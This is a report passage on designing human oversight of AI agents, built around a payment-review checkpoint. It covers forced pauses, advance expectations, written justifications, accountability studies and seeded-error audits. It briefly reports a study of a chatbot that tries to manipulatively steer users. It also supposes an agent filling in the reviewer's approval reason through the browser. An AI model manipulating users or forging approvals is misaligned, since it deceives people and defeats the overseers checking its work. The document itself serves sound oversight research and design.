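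The evidence on forced waits is similarly mixed. Srinivasan and Thomason found that inserting pauses at selected moments reduced overreliance but not underreliance. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), longer decisions were associated with more rejection of both wrong and right advice. This is a correlation, and people may take longer over cases they find doubtful. Participants in the same study tended to defer more to wrong advice when the stakes were higher, so a designer cannot rely on a large payment to make the reviewer more independent.

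### A failure in psychiatric decisions

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 373 people in which Vejandla and colleagues tried three forcing interventions on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The interventions did not reduce the bias that came from the AI's recommendations. The failure was particularly marked among people with a low need for cognition, which fits the pattern that Buçinca and colleagues reported.

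The kind of error may explain the difference. In the meal experiment, the AI made occasional mistakes that people could check against a photograph. Bias is harder to see because each recommendation can look reasonable and the pattern appears only across many patients, so thinking harder about one patient would not reveal it. This is a conjecture, and a difference in the forcing interventions could equally be responsible.

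A separate experiment on mental health emergencies changed the form of the AI's advice instead of the reviewer's process. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians decided whether to send medical help or the police. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When a similarly biased system flagged a feature of the case without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased.

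### Leaving the verdict out

That result suggests a fourth design, in which the interface never shows the AI's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of helping people check facts, using questions on which the AI was unsure. Adding the AI's evidence, without its verdict, to ordinary search results raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no measurable harm. No other form of help improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

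A designer can also withhold part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest route through a network and 210 people correcting short texts. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, people were less likely to rely on a wrong answer when they saw a partial solution than when they saw a suggestion with no explanation, but a complete solution worked better still. Making people fill in gaps is therefore not always the best use of their effort.

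The better payment screen already leaves out the verdict "ready to pay". But an agent's proposed action is harder to hide than a verdict on a fact, because the reviewer eventually has to approve the payment itself.

### From one decision to forty steps

All of these experiments gave people a problem that they could solve alone in a few minutes. An agent's user cannot do a forty-step task first without making the agent pointless. They can commit to something smaller:

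- **An expected result**, such as a payment run of $200,000.
- **A range**, such as a total between $195,000 and $205,000.
- **Acceptance criteria**, such as "no invoice appears twice, and the company has confirmed every account".
- **A condition for refusal**, such as "I will reject any new account that nobody has confirmed by telephone".

Asking the person for an expected result or range is useful when they know roughly how the work should turn out. Someone who asks an agent to research an unfamiliar subject can't give one, but can still say what sources the answer must be based on and what would make them reject it.

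None of the experiments described so far tested whether committing to one of these before an agent's run helps people catch its errors. The case for doing so rests on studies of single decisions, as does most of the evidence for forcing, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues. They warn that repeated interventions in longer interactions may compete for the user's attention, and in their experiment a compulsory written reply had no detectable advantage over a plain warning. Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing questions on AI plans with 214 people and had some success, but participants answered the questions after the AI had produced its plan.

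The closest test of a smaller commitment is a reason for caution. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), some participants answered parts of a problem without seeing the model's answers, while others received more direct help. On questions the AI had answered correctly, direct help raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points over working alone. People who answered only the parts scored 25.1 points lower than those with direct help, or about 8 points below working alone. When the AI was wrong, the two groups did not differ significantly. Participants who answered the parts showed less sign of overreliance, but they lost the benefit of a correct AI and did not clearly catch more of its mistakes. A reviewer at a checkpoint would see the agent's full proposal after committing, which might avoid that loss.

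The permission rules in Yan's experiment were also a kind of advance commitment, but participants mostly chose "ask", which did not commit them to a decision. A condition for refusal should therefore specify the event that triggers the refusal, and the software should hold the action when that event occurs.

The best time to ask for a reviewer's judgement is when they start the agent, or while it is working. A reviewer who would otherwise be watching the agent can use some of that time to write down what they expect. The software must hide the agent's interim results until the reviewer has finished writing.

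### Two numbers before the payment run

Suppose the reviewer must fill in two boxes before the payment run appears. The first is for the expected total, which the reviewer takes from the purchase orders for goods that have arrived. The second is for the number of suppliers that have changed their bank accounts since the last run. The reviewer gets this number from a log of changes that staff have confirmed by telephone. This week the reviewer enters $200,000 and zero.

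The run then shows a total of $200,000 and one changed account. The totals agree because the packaging supplier's invoice is for the right amount and sending $20,000 to a different account does not change the sum, so only the second box exposes the problem. Other errors would give different results.

| Error | Does the total reveal it? | Does the number of changed accounts reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
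| The agent pays a $5,000 invoice twice | Yes, the run comes to $205,000 | No |
| The agent leaves out an $8,000 invoice | Yes, the run comes to $192,000 | No |
| A fraudster changes the packaging supplier's account | No | Yes, the reviewer expected none |
| The agent overpays one supplier by $2,000 and underpays another by the same amount | No, the errors cancel out | No |
| The agent misses a genuine change that the reviewer expected and accepts a fraudulent one | No | No, both numbers are one |
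| The reviewer has already read the fraudster's email and believed it | No | No, both numbers are one |
| A purchase order contains the wrong price and the invoice repeats it | No, both totals include the mistake | No |

Asking the reviewer to name the suppliers, instead of saying how many there are, would expose the fraudulent change that replaced a genuine one, unless the reviewer had believed the email. The reviewer's expectation is independent only if it comes from an independent source. For example, a reviewer who looked up the number in the supplier records would find the change that the agent had already entered there.

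The payment software already flags the fortieth payment by holding transfers to changed accounts, so the second box is there to change how the reviewer approaches that payment. If the results from single decisions carry over, someone who has just written that no supplier has a confirmed change is less likely to treat a changed account as routine. The first box is harder to justify because software can add up the purchase orders more reliably than a person can. The company should ask for a total only if the reviewer knows something missing from the records, such as an agreement to withhold payment for damaged goods.

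When there is a mismatch, the software should keep the reviewer's original entry, hold the affected payment and show the disagreement to a second person, who can ask for the record of the telephone call. If the software instead invites the reviewer to correct their figure, they may change zero to one and carry on, much as participants in the experiments by Agudo and colleagues gave up correct judgements.

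If the total takes three minutes to work out and the number of changed accounts takes one, answering both questions takes about three and a half hours a year over 52 weekly runs. Checking all forty invoices by hand, at four minutes each, would take about 139 hours. Late deliveries and partial invoices also cause harmless mismatches. If one run in four has such a mismatch and each takes ten minutes to explain, that adds about two hours a year. Accepting any total within $6,000 of the expected one would avoid some of that work, but would also let the duplicate $5,000 payment through. If the company leaves the total to software and asks only about changed accounts, answering takes the reviewer less than an hour a year.

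## Requiring written reasons before approval

When a payment comes up for review, the software can keep the "Approve" button inactive until the reviewer has written an answer to a question. Designers hope that writing will make the reviewer think and leave a record for a colleague or an auditor to read. There is some evidence, most of it from before AI agents existed, that people decide more carefully when they expect to explain themselves. There is much less evidence that the writing itself improves decisions.

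### Five kinds of required answer

A required answer can take several forms, each intended to cause a different kind of thinking.

| Form | Intended thinking | Question about the changed account |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text reason | Connecting the decision to evidence | "Apart from the email and invoice, what have you checked that shows this account belongs to the supplier?" |
| Naming an assumption | Finding what the agent took for granted | "What must be true for this payment to be safe that nobody has confirmed?" |
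| Predicting a failure | Following a mistake to its consequences | "If the email is false, what happens after the money leaves, and who will notice first?" |
| Strongest objection | Looking for evidence against the proposal | "What is the best reason not to pay this account today?" |
| Typing a critical detail | Looking closely at the item that could be wrong | "Type the last four digits of the new account number, as the supplier read them to you." |

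A reviewer could answer the assumption, failure and objection questions well without making a phone call, and still approve the payment. The free-text question is more demanding because the reviewer must state what they have done.

Software commonly asks people to type a detail to confirm an action. GitHub, for example, makes people type a repository's name before they delete it. This helps prevent them from deleting the wrong repository, but gives them no reason to reconsider deleting the one they chose. Copying an account number from the screen has the same limit. Asking reviewers for the digits the supplier read out by phone is better, although a reviewer who skipped the call could still copy them from the invoice.

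Research on other kinds of judgement gives some support to asking reviewers for an objection. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that asking people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be fair. Asking about assumptions can help because reviewers make them without noticing. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

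### An experiment with questions about AI plans

In 2025, Ghosh and colleagues compared an assumptions question with a what-if question. They had 214 people review plans and drafts that OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks. Everyone saw the same material, and three of the plans contained a deliberate error.

| Task | Error in the plan |
|---|---|
| Write a short library notice, as a warm-up | None |
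| Analyse customers' reviews of an app | A step emphasised the praise, although many reviews were negative |
| Write a persuasive essay | None |
| Reorganise the minutes of a council meeting | An essential step was missing |
| Summarise a news article | The plan included irrelevant steps |

Each draft followed its plan, so it contained the plan's error. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered any questions assigned to their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers then read the feedback to see whether each person had found the error or wrongly criticised sound work.

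The 45 people in the assumptions group chose at least one step of the plan and selected the assumptions behind it. For each step, they saw one plausible assumption and one distractor, and could also write their own. The 50 people in the what-if group chose the most critical step and wrote what would happen if it failed or changed. Another 59 people answered both kinds of question, and 60 only clicked "Proceed".

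| Measure | Best group | Worst group | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting flawed work (overreliance) | Assumptions | What-if | Assumptions better than what-if (*p* = 0.008) |
| Rejecting sound work (underreliance) | Assumptions | No question | None |
| Overall accuracy of feedback | Assumptions | What-if | Assumptions better than what-if (*p* = 0.04) |

Neither question led to significantly different results from no question on any of these measures. The assumptions question may have helped people, the what-if question may have distracted them, or both may have happened. Answering both questions had no significant advantage either.

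Ghosh and colleagues give the size of the difference in overreliance as Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association on a scale from 0 to 1. The two groups contained 95 people, who each judged three flawed pieces of work, making 285 judgements:

V = √(χ² ÷ number of judgements) = √(10.25 ÷ 285) = 0.19

Here χ² measures how far the results differ from those expected if the groups did equally well. For two groups of similar size, a V of 0.19 means a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. That could be a useful improvement, but the calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is because it treats three judgements by one person as if they came from three people.

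The experiment is also weak evidence for making people write. Participants could answer the more successful question by ticking a box, but had to type an answer to the less successful one. The listed assumptions may also have given people a hint about what to look for. Every group, including the one with no extra question, wrote feedback and knew that the researchers would review it for correctness and quality. The experiment therefore compares different questions without varying whether people wrote or expected their writing to be reviewed.

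Dropouts may also have affected the results. Ghosh and colleagues assigned participants to groups in rotation and attribute the uneven group sizes to people leaving early. If the groups began at the same size, at least a quarter of the assumptions group left, and those who stayed may have been more patient. The number of questions does not explain the uneven dropout, because 59 people remained in the group that answered both kinds.

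The paper's abstract reports that users found the what-if question more helpful, but its detailed results do not support this. Helpfulness ratings for the two questions did not differ significantly, and only the group that answered both gave significantly higher ratings. In separate interviews, 12 people tried both questions and reviewed work with no question. Six preferred the assumptions question and four the what-if question. One interviewee had not known how to begin checking a draft until the assumptions question led them back to the plan, where they noticed that the AI was relying on information it did not have.

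### A contradiction in the adjusted results

Ghosh and colleagues also used a statistical model to adjust for differences between tasks and between participants. Read literally, the model's estimate reverses their main finding, with the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group 0.45 times those in the group with no question (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75).

Based on the appendix, a likely explanation is that the analysis coded wrong judgements as 1 and right ones as 0, so the model predicted errors instead of accuracy. The last column below shows what the model's figures would mean in that case.

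| Group | Rank on unadjusted accuracy | Accuracy reported from the model | Accuracy if the coding was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both questions | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| No question | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4 | 58% | 42% |

The model reverses the order of the four groups in the unadjusted results. It also shows people as more accurate on flawed plans, when they were less accurate on them in the unadjusted results. Differences between participants can hardly explain this second reversal, because the same people did all five tasks. The paper's text describes the assumptions question as making incorrect judgements less likely, which is also consistent with reversed coding.

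However, the appendix defines 1 as a correct judgement, and its summary repeats that the assumptions group had the lowest adjusted accuracy. Reversed coding is still the most likely explanation, but Ghosh and colleagues never mention it, and only the original data or a correction could confirm it.

Reversed coding would turn the odds ratio of 0.45 into about 2.2 in favour of the assumptions question, a significant advantage over no question (*p* = 0.002). But the appendix also gives *p* = 0.33 for the same comparison after correcting for multiple tests. With only six possible pairs of groups, the correction should not raise 0.002 above about 0.012. Because this is the second inconsistency in the analysis, the model's results cannot show whether the assumptions question is better than no question.

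### Expecting to explain a decision

Psychologists studied automation bias for decades before AI agents existed, and some tested whether accountability reduces it. In this research, accountability means expecting to have to justify one's decisions or performance. The experiments below used older forms of automation, mostly in simulated tasks.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, shows how strong the bias toward following automated advice can be. Students did simulated flight tasks, some with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. Those with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Even so, they followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

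In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students showed less automation bias when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students doing a simulated combat identification task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

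The result did not carry over to professional pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors, but this may mean only that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check more. The lack of effect from imposed accountability suggests that telling professionals to be accountable may add little to the responsibility they already feel.

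Little of this research involves AI agents. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources with an AI agent, and half of them expected to justify their strategy. Accountability increased sharing, but this result does not show whether people caught more of the agent's mistakes. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins notes that accountability has reduced some biases and encouraged more complex thinking, but questions whether findings about interactions between people apply to automation.

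In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking only if people know before forming a view that they will have to explain it, and do not know which answer the audience prefers. The audience should also be well informed and interested in how they reached the decision. People who learn of the requirement only after deciding tend to defend what they have already chosen.

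*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) also warns that anticipating another person's preferences can make decisions worse. If a manager who wants every invoice paid on time reads the reviewer's explanations, the reviewer may learn to write convincing reasons for paying. Someone with no stake in prompt payment, such as an internal auditor, would be a better reader.

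### Written reasons in medicine

The largest test of written justification concerned antibiotics. Doctors often prescribe these drugs for coughs and colds that the drugs cannot cure, even though guidelines advise against it. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested three ways to reduce this prescribing, including written justification, over 18 months with 248 clinicians in 47 primary care practices. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the trial's protocol, explains that the researchers randomly assigned whole practices to any combination of the three, or none.

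With "accountable justification", the software asked clinicians to explain in writing why they were prescribing an antibiotic, and the explanation appeared in the patient's record. If they left the box empty, the record read "no justification given". They could avoid the entry by cancelling the prescription. "Suggested alternatives" listed other treatments, while "peer comparison" sent clinicians emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers.

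The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for conditions that did not call for them.

| Remedy | At the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with no remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 percentage points (not significant) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 percentage points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 percentage points |

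The evidence that written justification reduced prescribing is persuasive because the trial was large and measured real prescriptions. But prescribing also fell by 11 points in practices that received no intervention, so most of the fall from 23.2% to 5.2% would probably have happened anyway. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a smaller pilot, reports that inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, yet none of the interventions was significantly related to the fall. A company that adds a reasons box and then sees fewer errors could easily credit the box with a change that had other causes.

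The benefit also faded after the trial ended. ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports that inappropriate prescribing rose once the interventions stopped. In the justification group, it rose from 6.1% to 10.2% over the following year, so 18 months of having to write reasons had not established a lasting habit.

In this trial, the researchers counted only prescriptions for conditions where antibiotics were inappropriate, so any reduction was an improvement. At a payment checkpoint, however, most changes of bank account are genuine. Requiring written reasons could make reviewers approve fewer changes simply because approval takes more effort, without helping them identify the fraudulent ones.

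Drug safety alerts are one case in which people must give reasons many times a day. They warn doctors about problems such as dangerous drug combinations, and doctors can override them. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found override rates between 49% and 96%. Many overrides are reasonable because the alert does not matter for the particular patient.

In *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six US Veterans Affairs medical centres. Doctors had to enter a reason when overriding the most serious alerts, but in 53% of cases the entry amounted to "no reason provided". The researchers judged only 20% of the reasons clinically useful for checking the order.

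### The writing and the reader

Written justification worked in the antibiotic trial but produced mostly useless entries in drug alerts. This may be because an antibiotic justification, or its absence, stood out in the patient's record. Medical Xpress' *Effectiveness of behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016) reports that the two interventions with a social element had significant effects, while suggested alternatives, which had no social element, did not. Written justification was not necessary for improvement, since peer comparison worked without it.

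*Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of trials, also found that interventions combining accountability with performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone.

This evidence suggests that having a reader matters more than the act of writing, but it does not completely separate the two. Clinicians who had to justify prescriptions were interrupted, had to make the effort of writing, and knew that someone might see what they wrote. Any of these could have changed their decision.

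A direct test would need four groups of reviewers. The catch rates below are invented to show the calculation.

| | Nobody will read or ask about the decision | A named colleague will read or ask about it |
|---|---|---|
| No written reason | 20% | 40% |
| Written reason | 25% | 50% |

In this example, writing alone adds 5 percentage points and the colleague alone adds 20. Together they add 30, 5 more than the sum of their separate effects. None of the experiments above compared all four arrangements. If real results were similar, a company would gain more from having a colleague ask about some decisions than from adding a text box that nobody reads.

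Poonsiriwong and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of adding a written response. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them. Without help, people followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. Timely warnings reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. The writing may have been useless or slightly distracting, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit.

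### Dialogs that force attention

Having people type a critical detail has better experimental support as a way to make them look at it. People clicking through warnings is a long-standing problem in computer security. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Komanduri and colleagues, 2013) tested changes to security dialogs, called attractors. Some only highlighted the important information. Others temporarily blocked the risky choice to direct attention to that information, for instance by making people type the highlighted text.

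In one experiment, participants answered the same dialog many times while its highlighted field contained nothing useful. The field then changed to show information they needed for the decision. Participants whose dialogs used blocking attractors were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those with an ordinary dialog. This suggests that a well-placed interruption can still direct attention after people have grown used to a dialog.

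The finding applies most directly to noticing that an account number has changed. It does not show that typing the number would make a reviewer call the supplier. The participants could make the right decision from information in the dialog, but a reviewer cannot confirm who owns the account from the payment screen.

Even an effective dialog works less well with repetition. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings, a process called habituation, and that varying a warning's appearance slows the decline. They also cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded a warning much less often when it appeared at a moment that interfered less with their current task. The software at the payment checkpoint could therefore show its question after the reviewer has finished with the thirty-nine ordinary payments.

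### How required answers fail

The most visible failure is that reviewers write stock phrases such as "checked", "per email" or "OK to pay", because any text activates the approval button. They use the same words for routine and unusual payments. Requiring a minimum length does little to prevent this, since "checked and everything is OK" contains no more evidence than "checked". A menu of reasons makes answers easier to count, but it lets a hurried reviewer choose the first plausible item.

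A reviewer may also decide first and invent the reason afterwards, without knowing it. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. They sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking people to explain their choice. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring a face they had not chosen. At a checkpoint, an invented reason may repeat the agent's summary or mention a check that the telephone and payment records do not support.

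Reviewers can now have an AI write the reason. An AI-written reason may look better than an honest one, because a model can turn the invoice and the supplier's email into a clear case for paying. Warning signs include a long answer that appears all at once, the same phrasing from several reviewers, and a reviewer who cannot answer a simple question about the reason they submitted. None of these proves that an AI wrote it, and some people legitimately need writing help. An agent that controls the reviewer's browser might also fill in the reason itself, so the software should accept approvals only through a channel that the agent cannot use.

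Some software projects have faced this problem with AI-written code. Under the compiler project LLVM's policy on AI tools, contributors must read and review the output before asking others to review it, and should be able to answer questions about it. Ghostty, a terminal program, has told people not to contribute if they cannot explain their changes without AI. These rules let reviewers test a contributor's understanding in conversation, where a prepared paragraph is less useful. They also take maintainers' time, and neither project has tested whether its rule reduces errors.

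Too many questions can lead people to fill in answers routinely instead of thinking. One minute of writing for each of the forty invoices would take about 35 hours a year. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people who answered both kinds of question found them more mentally demanding than people who answered only the assumptions question, and were not significantly more accurate. The first signs of too many questions may be shorter answers, more repeated phrases and approvals that get faster as the day goes on.

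Finally, people may switch to a tool that does not ask for written reasons. Many Claude Code users turn off permission prompts, which suggests that this risk is serious, although it does not show how people would respond to an occasional written question. A company may notice that fewer changed accounts reach the checkpoint while more payments go through the bank's website or another agent. The remaining answers can look excellent because the least patient reviewers have stopped giving any.

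### Remedies and the evidence for them

Asking for facts is a better remedy for empty answers than asking for longer answers. The table separates measures that researchers have tested from those based mainly on design reasoning.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a specific fact from outside the agent's material, and compare it with another record | Stock phrases and AI-written reasons | None of the experiments above tested this |
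| Tell reviewers before they see the case that they must explain how they decided | Reasons invented afterwards | Psychologists have tested this in other kinds of judgement, but it may not transfer to agents |
| Make the answer visible to a named reader | Careless answers | Visible justifications helped in the antibiotic trial, but imposed accountability made no significant difference to pilots |
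| Ask one relevant question instead of several | Too many questions | In the experiment on AI plans, asking two kinds of question was not significantly better than asking one |
| Vary the dialog's appearance | Habituation | Research on security warnings found that this slows the loss of attention |
| Have the person explain the decision in conversation | AI-written reasons | Software projects use this approach but have not measured its effect |
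| Put the requirement in the payment system | Moving to another agent | No direct test, and people may still find another route to the bank |

A designer must also decide which choices require a reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting a reason for agreeing with an AI system as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements. If only disagreement requires a reason, a tired reviewer can avoid writing by accepting the proposal. Requiring a reason only for approval encourages reviewers to withhold it. That is acceptable for a changed account if the alternative to approval is a short hold, but not for an urgent action where delay could do harm.

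For the fortieth payment, the form could require the name of the person the reviewer called, the time of the call and the last four digits that the person read out. The software can compare the digits with the held payment, and the company can compare the time with its telephone records. The answers are short, and the reviewer does not have to compose an argument. A reviewer could still invent the name, but faking the call would now mean entering false information that a colleague can check.

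The reviewer should see these questions before deciding, and should be able to choose "Keep on hold" without writing a justification. If one supplier a week changes its account, and the call and form together take five minutes, the requirement takes a little over four hours a year.

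## Testing whether reviewers are still judging

Suppose the reviewer at the payment checkpoint has approved every changed account for a year. The suppliers may be honest and the reviewer careful, or the reviewer may have stopped calling suppliers. The approvals look the same either way, so the company needs to test the reviewer with cases whose answers it already knows. If the reviewer fails, the company needs to find out why.

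### What an approval rate can hide

If the company handles 50 changed accounts a year and one in a hundred is fraudulent, the chance of a year with no fraud is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. In those years, a perfect reviewer and one who never looks would both approve all 50 changes. A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped checking.

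Frequent disagreement does not prove good judgement either. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024) reports an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. Some participants had no AI, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

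Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They often rejected the AI's advice, but no more often when it came from the discriminatory system. Participants favoured women when they worked without AI, but favoured men when they used the generic AI.

The experiment is a harsh test of oversight because the researchers paid participants according to how well their chosen applicants performed, not for preventing discrimination. It shows what professionals do when they use an AI to choose the strongest applicant, and someone appointed to look for discrimination might do better. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment with simulated hiring advice, which also found that people's choices followed the AI's bias.

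### Signs of attention

A company could look for evidence of effort instead. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, examined several possible signs in a study of 36 people who used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a "silent defect" that broke a requirement but passed the checks participants had to run. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%).

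Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 attempts where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect but missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded.

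**Review time** was a better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. The coding study supports tracking review time, but it exaggerates the link because repairing a defect adds time to the tasks where participants caught it. Reviewers can also easily fake review time by leaving a window open.

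Counting keystrokes would be a misleading way to test whether reviewers are still judging. Participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, so a monitor that scored people on activity would have given lower scores to those who were probably reading. Eye movements and heart measurements weren't reliable signs either.

**Requests for more information** show that a reviewer is looking for something, but not necessarily in the right place. Participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory ones in 65 of the 71 attempts. They produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35, and in five of those they failed to see what it meant. In one task, for example, the code that added up a member's charges wrongly ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the defect, but testing a charge with an equal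 refund would, because the balance should be zero and was not. Similarly, the payment reviewer can reopen the invoice five times without learning who owns the new account. The company should record which evidence reviewers consult, because the number of requests alone is a poor measure of judgment.

**Later reversals** are direct evidence of wrong decisions, such as a payment the company has to recall or a rejected change that proves genuine. They come too slowly to be the main test. At the fraud rate above, the company would see one real case every two years on average, and an error might never be discovered. Some reversals result from facts that nobody could have known earlier.

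**Audits of written reasons** can show whether reviewers did what they wrote. An auditor can compare the time on each form with the telephone records. If 5% of the forms describe calls that never happened, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. Audits are less reliable at grading the quality of someone's thinking. Two of the researchers on the coding study independently classified a sample of participants' messages and tests and agreed on 75% of them. Even a truthful form does not show that the reviewer would have recognised a fraud.

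### How many seeded errors a test needs

Seeded errors fill that gap because the company knows the right answer. Suppose a reviewer catches 17 of 20. The catch rate is 85%, but a different 20 errors might have given a different result. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of errors and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

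centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.794

margin = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.154

The interval for the share of errors the reviewer catches runs from about 64% to 95%. The reviewer may be excellent, or may usually miss a third of errors and have been lucky in this test. Including more errors in the test narrows the interval slowly.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval |
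|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 64% to 95% |
| 40 | 34 | 71% to 93% |
| 100 | 85 | 77% to 91% |
| 200 | 170 | 79% to 89% |

Twenty seeded errors are enough to tell an attentive reviewer from an absent one, but detecting a decline takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 85% to 60%, the company needs about 50 seeded errors before the fall and 50 after it. For a fall from 85% to 75%, it needs about 250 before and 250 after. A reviewer who catches all 20 errors could still be missing about 14% of errors in general, and would have to catch 59 in a row to support a claim that their catch rate is at least 95%.

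Few companies can test one person that often. If the company added 50 false changes to its 50 genuine ones, half of the accounts at the checkpoint would be fraudulent, and reviewers would learn to expect fraud. People in earlier experiments caught more bad requests when these were common, so the test would probably overstate how well reviewers normally perform. Seeding one error a month per reviewer would avoid this, but it would take more than four years to collect 50 results for one person. A team of five would produce 50 results in ten months, but the pooled figure would not show which reviewer was weakest.

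The choice of errors matters as much as their number. In the coding study, participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, a difference that Dissanayake and colleagues had not seen in their pilot. On a test with 15 errors as easy as those in the easiest task and five as hard as those in the hardest, the same participants would score about 58%. With five easy errors and 15 hard ones, they would score about 25%. A company that changes the mix between tests can therefore make scores rise or fall even if its reviewers perform no differently. It should base the errors on real incidents, keep the mix constant and report results for each kind of error separately.

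False alarms need counting too. Imagine two reviewers who each catch 17 of 20 fraudulent changes. One also rejects 9 of 180 genuine changes, and the other rejects 90. A simple score subtracts the share of sound proposals rejected from the share of bad ones caught:

first reviewer: 85% − 5% = 80 points

second reviewer: 85% − 50% = 35 points

A reviewer who approves everything or rejects everything scores zero. The score treats the two kinds of mistake as equally serious, so a company that fears fraud more than delay should look at both rates as well as the difference between them. Refusing to pay after the supplier has confirmed the account counts as a false alarm, but holding a payment while waiting for the supplier to call back does not.

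### Running the test without real harm

Approving a seeded error must have no real effect, as in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers. The following procedure is a design proposal that no study has tested in a payments office.

1. Someone outside the payments team writes the false change and registers it with the payment software, which will refuse to send the money whatever the reviewer decides. The company first checks this block with a payment of one cent.
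2. The false account number appears only on the reviewer's screen. It never enters the supplier's real record, where another program might use it.
3. The supplier's contact knows that a test may happen. A reviewer who telephones will then hear the truth, that the supplier has not changed banks, and nobody at the supplier raises an alarm.
4. Reviewers know that the company runs tests, but not when. They learn the result as soon as they decide, so that nobody spends an afternoon investigating an invented fraud.
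5. The company includes some unusual but genuine changes, to measure false alarms, and keeps every seeded case out of its accounts and out of any data used to train the agent.

A reviewer who thinks a suspicious payment is "probably just the test" may treat a real fraud casually. The instructions should therefore be to hold any suspicious payment and call the supplier, even if the reviewer thinks it is a test.

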